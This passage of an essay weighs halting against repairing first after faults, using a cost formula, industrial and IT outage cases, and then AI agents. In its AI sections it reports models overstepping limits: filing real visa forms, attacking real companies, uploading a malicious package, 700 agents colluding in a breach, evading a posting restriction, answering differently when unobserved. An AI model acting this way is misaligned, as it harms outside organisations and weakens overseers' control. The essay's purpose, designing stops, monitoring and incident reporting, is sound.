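The figures in these examples are invented, except for the trading loss of $10 million a minute, which is roughly Knight's average.

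| | Site already down | Trading fault | Idle overnight task |
|---|---|---|---|
| H, per minute | $1,000 | $100,000 | $1 |
| D, per minute | $1,000 | $10 million | $0 |
| T | 30 minutes | 20 minutes | 480 minutes |
| R | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 1 minute |
| p | 90% | 100% | Unknown |
| L | $5,000 | $0 | $200,000 |
| Cheaper choice | Repair first | Disconnect | Halt, unless p is above about 99.8% |

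When a site is already down, H and D are equal because users have no service whether or not anyone is working on it. Trying a repair costs $5,000 for five minutes of outage plus a 10% chance of losing another $5,000, or $5,500 on average. It has a 90% chance of avoiding a $35,000 halt, which saves $31,500 on average. The responder should therefore repair first, which is cheaper whenever the repair has more than a 25% chance of working.

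Walcer and colleagues concluded from the YouTube outage that engineers should take bigger risks only in more severe outages. A desperate measure that makes sense when the whole site is down may be a bad idea when one page loads slowly. The formula leads to the same conclusion. In this example, repairing first is cheaper as long as a failed repair would add less than $265,000 to the loss. If the outage cost $100 a minute instead of $1,000, that limit would fall to $26,500.

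In the trading example, stopping is better even under the assumptions most favourable to a live repair, which are that it always works and does no extra damage. Five more minutes of faulty trading cost $50 million, while disconnecting the system for 25 minutes costs $2.5 million. A five-minute repair that is certain to work would be worth doing live only if help were more than eight hours away.

The assumed cost of $100,000 per minute of halted trading is probably too high. Knight's revenue in the previous quarter averaged about $12,000 per minute of market time, although a halt might also have driven customers away. Even at $1 million a minute, disconnecting would have cost half as much as staying connected. Nobody at Knight could have known the average loss per minute during the incident, but they did not need a precise figure. With a 20-minute wait and a 5-minute repair, disconnecting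 is cheaper whenever staying connected costs more than five times as much per minute as a halt.

The overnight task resembles PocketOS's position before the deletion. An obstacle has interrupted work that nobody needs before morning, and the quickest way around it might destroy valuable data. Waiting eight hours and then spending a minute on the repair costs $481. A failed self-repair costs $200,000 on top of that, so self-repair is worthwhile only if its success rate is above about 99.8%. Even at 99%, repairing first would cost an average of about $2,005, four times as much as waiting.

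Better backups would change that answer more than a better repairer would. If a restorable copy reduced the extra loss from $200,000 to $1,000, the required chance would drop from 99.8% to 68%. This supports GitLab's decision to focus on making mistakes easy to reverse.

### What the formula leaves out

A repair can destroy evidence of what went wrong. A restart, for example, clears the program's memory. Engineers can save logs and, as Google advises, document each change so that they can return the system to its earlier setup. The formula leaves out the chance that the fault may return after a successful repair if its cause remains unknown.

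Lost evidence can be added to the cost of trying a repair first. Suppose that losing the evidence makes a second incident 20 percentage points more likely, and that a second incident would cost $10,000. That adds $2,000 to the cost of trying. It does not change the decision for the site that is already down, where trying would cost $7,500 and save $31,500. In the overnight task, it rules out self-repair, because even a repair that was certain to work could save only $481. However, a halt can also destroy evidence, since cutting the power clears the memory.

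The value of learning from a stop is harder to estimate. If a worker fixes the same loose bolt every morning, each repair may disrupt work less than a stop would, but a stop that led to a better tool might have caused less disruption over a year. Lean Blog notes that a fast response to the same problem every day still leaves improvement work to do. But stopping does not guarantee that anyone learns, as the unreported stops at the Romanian hospital showed.

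The most serious difficulty is estimating p. Every percentage point by which a responder overestimates it adds a hidden expected cost equal to 1% of L + H(T + R), which is $400 for the site that is already down and about $2,005 for the overnight task. The responder at the site could overestimate p by more than 60 percentage points and still make the right decision, while the one handling the overnight task has almost no room for error. A responder who believes an overnight repair is 99.9% safe will expect it to cost less than half as much as waiting, but if the true figure is 95%, its expected cost is about 20 times that of waiting.

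Establishing that a repair is reliable enough for the overnight task is also hard. An engineer would need to see the repair succeed about 1,250 times in a row to be 95% confident that its chance of success was high enough. Few teams could collect such a record even for a routine procedure, and a newly devised repair has no record at all. A rough estimate that would be good enough for a required chance of 25% is not precise enough for one of 99.8%.

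People who caused the fault may also base their estimate on the false belief that led to the mistake. A second estimate from a colleague helps only if the colleague checks the facts independently.

The formula also includes only the costs that someone enters, and the firm making the decision may not bear all of them. According to the SEC, Knight's trades made up more than half the volume in 37 stocks whose prices moved by more than 10%, and some other investors got worse prices as a result. Knight's $460 million loss does not include those investors' losses. At a hospital, the patient bears most of the harm from continuing to operate during an incident, and it may not make sense to put a price per minute on that harm.

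The formula assumes that help always succeeds, which can favour halting, and that damage accumulates at a steady rate, which can favour running on. If the first person to arrive may be unable to fix the fault, the expected loss from a halt is greater than H(T + R). If the fault is spreading, the loss from running on is greater than DR. If a halt leaves work half done, the formula also needs a one-off term for restarting it safely. Toyota's fixed-position stop shows that there can be options besides halting and repairing first.

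### Signalling is a separate choice

The formula compares halting with repairing first. It does not justify keeping quiet about the fault, and a small change to it shows the harm done by not reporting it.

As written, it describes a responder who calls for help only after a failed repair, and then waits the full T minutes. Suppose instead that the responder sends a message before starting. Help is then on its way during the attempt, and if the repair fails, only T − R minutes of waiting remain. As long as the repair takes less time than the wait, the message saves an average of:

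(1 − p)HR

For the site that is already down, a message that takes a few seconds to send saves a tenth of $5,000, or $500. If the repair had only an even chance of working, the message would save $2,500. Someone who halts has an even stronger reason to ask for help at once, because the wait for help does not begin until they do. Ten minutes of silence would add $10,000 to the cost of halting.

These savings include only waiting time. A colleague who reads the message may know that the repair will fail, or that it isn't needed, as with GitLab's silent copying tool.

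Signalling takes some of colleagues' attention, but this is mainly a reason to choose the right kind of signal. Google commonly opens a bug report for every issue, and many of its teams discourage people from taking problems straight to an individual, partly because a few well-known colleagues would get most of the work. It reserves the all-hands emergency for events like a complete global outage. Mace similarly writes in her O'Reilly article that nobody needs to wake an expert at 2 a.m. if a mitigation will hold until morning. For the overnight task, a note that someone reads in the morning is enough.

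People can signal a problem even when stopping work is impossible or unwise. Virginia Mason Institute describes a surgeon who made an error while operating in a difficult area, announced it immediately and called for help. On an assembly line, a fault may occasionally have to move on to the next station. A Lean Blog reader who learned about the andon cord from former Toyota managers commented that this can be the right decision if the people receiving the faulty work know about it and agree.

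The signal also has to get through. In February 2017, a fault at Google logged millions of users out of their devices and services. According to Walcer and colleagues, teams had expected to manage incidents over Google's own chat and video services, which were a poor choice when so many people could not log in. They recommend setting up a backup channel that does not depend on the system at fault and testing it in advance. Without a tested backup, T may be much longer than the organisation assumed.

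People do have reasons to stay silent, but these are mostly personal drawbacks of speaking up, which the formula leaves out. Some staff at Virginia Mason said they did not report problems because earlier reports had changed nothing, colleagues would shun them, or reporting took too long. Graban's guide in Japan told him that speaking up doesn't come naturally to workers there either, because they value harmony highly, and that the cord makes it easier. An organisation that wants early signals has to reduce these drawbacks for the people who send them.

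In one case, the message should wait briefly. If a trading system is losing $10 million a minute, spending ten seconds typing a warning before disconnecting it would cost about $1.7 million. Whoever can reach the switch should disconnect the system first and then tell everyone else.

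## How far an AI agent's situation matches these conditions

An AI agent that makes a mistake in coding or office work can usually stop without doing much harm, because stopping only delays a report or a piece of code. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a test in which an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, stopping would have lost Anthropic only a practice run, but the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August 2026, none of which the department processed.

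Stopping does more harm when an agent runs a live service. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers about a million randomly chosen actions by agents built on its Claude models. Nearly half were software engineering, and smaller groups included sorting customer service requests and releasing fixes to live web applications. If an agent that answers customers stops, they get no answers, so its owner has the same reason as Google's engineers to restore service first. Even then, the owner can often stop the agent from changing anything while keeping the service running.

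### What an agent can undo

Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Most single mistakes should therefore be repairable, but if the irreversible actions were spread evenly, a task of 100 actions would have a better than even chance of including at least one.

The estimate also comes from Claude, which classified each action from its immediate context. A command to delete a test disk can look just like a command to delete a live database, and PocketOS's agent seems to have confused the two. An agent that misspells a word in its own draft should correct it, but if it has deleted a file from a shared folder, it should ask before restoring anything, because restoring files carelessly could overwrite other people's work.

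### How long help takes

Toyota's team leader arrives within seconds, and a coding agent's user may be able to respond almost as quickly. In early 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, typically worked for about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. But longer tasks are now common enough that OpenAI considers checking actions one at a time inadequate for runs that can last hours, days or weeks. Someone who gives an agent a task on Friday evening may not look at it until Monday.

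A long wait makes any halt more disruptive. An eight-hour wait may be acceptable for an overnight coding task, but a live service needs either a person on call or a tested mitigation that the agent can run alone.

The wait also makes an unsupervised repair riskier. If a repair goes wrong at 10 p.m. and nobody looks until morning, the agent may spend the night building on damaged data or trying further repairs.

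### Telling a live system from a practice one

An agent that wrongly believes it is working on a test system will underestimate the harm its next action could do. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests. The instructions told the models to attack a fictional target and said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access.

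One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 real systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not. Anthropic then changed the evidence at points in the record and reran the model from there. Stronger evidence that a system was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

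Mythos 5 also noted several times that its next step would work whether its surroundings were real or simulated. But an agent deciding whether to stop should assume that a system is live if it cannot tell.

Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. This suggests that clearly stating what an agent may touch can help, at least with some models.

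An internal research model stopped attacking as soon as it identified its target as real. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes Anthropic calling this the behaviour it most wanted to see. But Anthropic later found that this may have been luck, because the model kept attacking in most of the reruns.

We can infer little from these tests about how often an ordinary coding agent would cause such harm. The models had instructions to attack something and ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its released models. Newer models also did better. In a simulated exercise with no legitimate solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Still, an agent uses the same judgement to assess its own repair, so its confidence is weak evidence that the repair is safe.

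### Speed and copies

An agent can do irreversible damage faster than anyone can react, as the nine-second deletion at PocketOS showed, but the steps leading up to the damage are often much slower. In Anthropic's four incidents, each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. OpenAI describes a model that was told to post its results only to an internal chat service. It spent an hour finding a way around a restriction, then posted them on a public website. A monitor had that hour to notice what the model was trying to do, even though nobody could have stopped the final command in time.

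Copies of an agent can share a fault. For example, four separate runs of Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company. If a mistake comes from the model, the instructions or a shared tool, it resembles the broken thread in Toyoda's loom. Stopping one copy leaves the others running with the same fault, so the warning has to reach whoever manages all the copies, who may need to pause every copy doing similar work.

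Agents can also spread a fault by communicating. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. The evaluator METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with each other, and about 700 had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, 2026).

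Another copy of the same model can still give a useful second opinion, depending on what it is shown. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual results from the incident, without the preceding history, they were much more likely to take them as signs of a real system. But a monitor that read the original model's reasoning accepted its claim that everything was simulated. An agent asking a second copy to check a repair should therefore send the raw results without its own explanation.

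### An agent's fixed position

Stopping an agent partway through a task can leave a system broken. Suppose an agent is moving 1,000 customer records to a new database and deleting each one from the old database as it goes. After 600 records, it notices that it has been garbling the phone numbers. Stopping would leave both databases incomplete, but carrying on would garble the phone numbers in the remaining 400 records.

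The agent could have avoided this choice by copying all the records first and deleting nothing until someone had checked the copy. It could then have stopped at any record while the old database kept working. Similarly, an agent that edits a separate copy of a programmer's code can stop partway and leave the original intact. Database software can also group several changes into a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all.

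An agent's fixed position could therefore be the nearest point at which the live system works without the agent. After noticing a mistake, the agent would finish or cancel the current step to reach that point, then wait. If the current step is causing the harm, the agent should stop at once, as Toyota's line does for a safety hazard.

The agent also needs a way to stop, equivalent to the andon cord. In the fourth of Anthropic's incidents, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Designers should let an agent end a task unfinished and explain why.

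### How often agents ask, and whether they own up

Anthropic used Claude to sort 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions in Claude Code by their causes. A turn is the stretch of work between a user's request and the agent's next stop. The most common reasons were:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing context or corrections | 32% |
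| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a request | 13% | They already had enough help | 7% |
| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | They had changed the requirements | 5% |

Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and it asked more often than users interrupted it. New users interrupted about 5% of turns and experienced users about 9%. Anthropic warns that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moments.

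Asking for help before acting is different from admitting a mistake afterwards. The list of common reasons for stopping does not include reporting an error, although the list is not exhaustive. A better test would give agents tasks in which some of their actions cause damage, then compare the logs with what the agents told their users.

The security incidents provide a little evidence. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to conceal their actions, but it learned of the incidents by searching its records. It first reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, then identified a fourth in August, seven months after it happened. As with the warning emails at Knight Capital, the evidence was already available, but nobody had looked at it.

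Mythos 5 gave inconsistent answers when Anthropic questioned it about the incident. It was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. The internal research model, by contrast, acknowledged that its reasoning had been biased. Given these mixed results, an agent's owner should not rely on the agent alone to raise the alarm. A separate monitor should be able to raise it too.

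### Who else can stop an agent

The user is often the person best placed to stop a coding agent. According to AI Agent Index's *Claude Code*, users can pause or stop that agent at any time. IT Brief New Zealand reports that OpenAI has built monitoring that can pause a long session without waiting for the user, who then reviews the case and decides whether the model should continue. OpenAI had found that its model retained instructions less reliably during long runs, and changed its training to address this. An instruction to stop after a mistake may therefore be least reliable late in a long task, when the user is also least likely to be watching.

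AI companies can halt their own training and testing. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August. According to Fortune (2026), it then introduced a rule that monitoring tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they must pause the run immediately. This is a stop-the-line rule, but it allows much more time before the stop than Toyota's does. The model may keep working for an hour after the first sign of trouble, so the rule suits slow problems better than sudden ones.

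OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, says that such training now runs without live internet access. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. That is too slow to stop a nine-second deletion but very fast compared with a ten-hour attack. Most of the delay will probably come from noticing the problem and deciding to act.

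Control Room also stops the models' output if Control Room itself fails. This is sensible for research, where a false alarm delays some experiments. On a live service, a fault in the safety system could then cause an outage. Stopping a model's output also may not undo or even stop what the model has started. For example, a malicious package stays in a public repository until someone removes it.

Someone then has to decide when work can resume. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from three US government agencies, also recommends checking and strengthening containment before agents resume. Google's team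 did not have to meet such a condition when it restarted the faulty Google Home release.

### Telling the people affected

A company can stop its agent without telling the people whose systems the agent has entered. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), so for about three months it could not check what the agent had reached or fix the weakness. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Nobody could have relied in June on the effects being small.

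A company may disclose an incident late because it is reluctant to speak or because it detected the incident late. A rule requiring prompt notice helps only after detection. Current rules also leave out some serious cases. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. In October 2026, according to Hoefer, a White House task force said AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models.

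The guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA also advises companies to set criteria for recognising near-misses, in which an agent could foreseeably have caused an incident but did not. Without such criteria, near-misses may go unrecorded, as most did at the Romanian hospital.

### The case against frequent stops

If an agent stops too often, its user may end up doing the work or approving requests without reading them. Claude Code asks for approval before each action by default, but new users let it run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Anthropic argues that a legal requirement to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. Anthropic sells such an agent and so benefits from lighter rules, but alarm fatigue in hospitals is an independent reason to take the argument seriously.

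Suppose an agent takes 200 actions on a task, and each request for approval takes the user 15 seconds. Approving every action takes 50 minutes. If only irreversible actions need approval, and they make up 0.8% of the total, the user can expect one or two requests, which take at most half a minute. The agent may fail to recognise an irreversible action, so the systems it uses should restrict such actions where they can. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions applies even if the agent misidentifies what it is deleting.

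Experienced users interrupted Claude Code more often, although they approved fewer actions in advance, which suggests that many were still watching it. But watching works poorly for a task that runs overnight.

The objection applies mainly to asking permission before every action, since stopping after a serious mistake should happen much less often. A coding agent that breaks a test can fix its code and mention the problem in its summary. It should stop if it has damaged something outside its task, or if the only way forward requires access that nobody gave it. Even then, it can send a message and keep working on parts of the task the mistake has not affected.

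### Which rule fits which work

Neither rule suits all agents, because the cost of waiting and the quality of the available repairs vary so much.

| Kind of work | What the agent should do after a mistake |
|---|---|
| Drafts, or code on a separate copy | Correct the mistake and report it with the finished work |
| Coding or office work with access to live data or other people's accounts | Follow the stop-the-line rule: signal, halt at the next safe point and leave the repair to a person |
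| A live service with a tested mitigation | Follow the mitigate-first rule: signal and run the mitigation within limits set beforehand |
| A live service without a tested mitigation | Page someone and make no more changes, but leave the service up unless it is doing greater harm |
| Trading, payments or messages sent in bulk | Disconnect at once, then signal |

The company should also be able to halt a new model from outside during training and testing, because the model may not detect its own mistake.

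The hardest case is when an agent causes an outage in a service it runs. Users need the service back quickly, but the agent's judgement has just failed. It can reasonably run a rollback that engineers have tested for that situation, because that decision relies mostly on their earlier work. If the rollback fails, the agent should tell the person on call exactly what it changed and what it has not checked, rather than improvise another repair.
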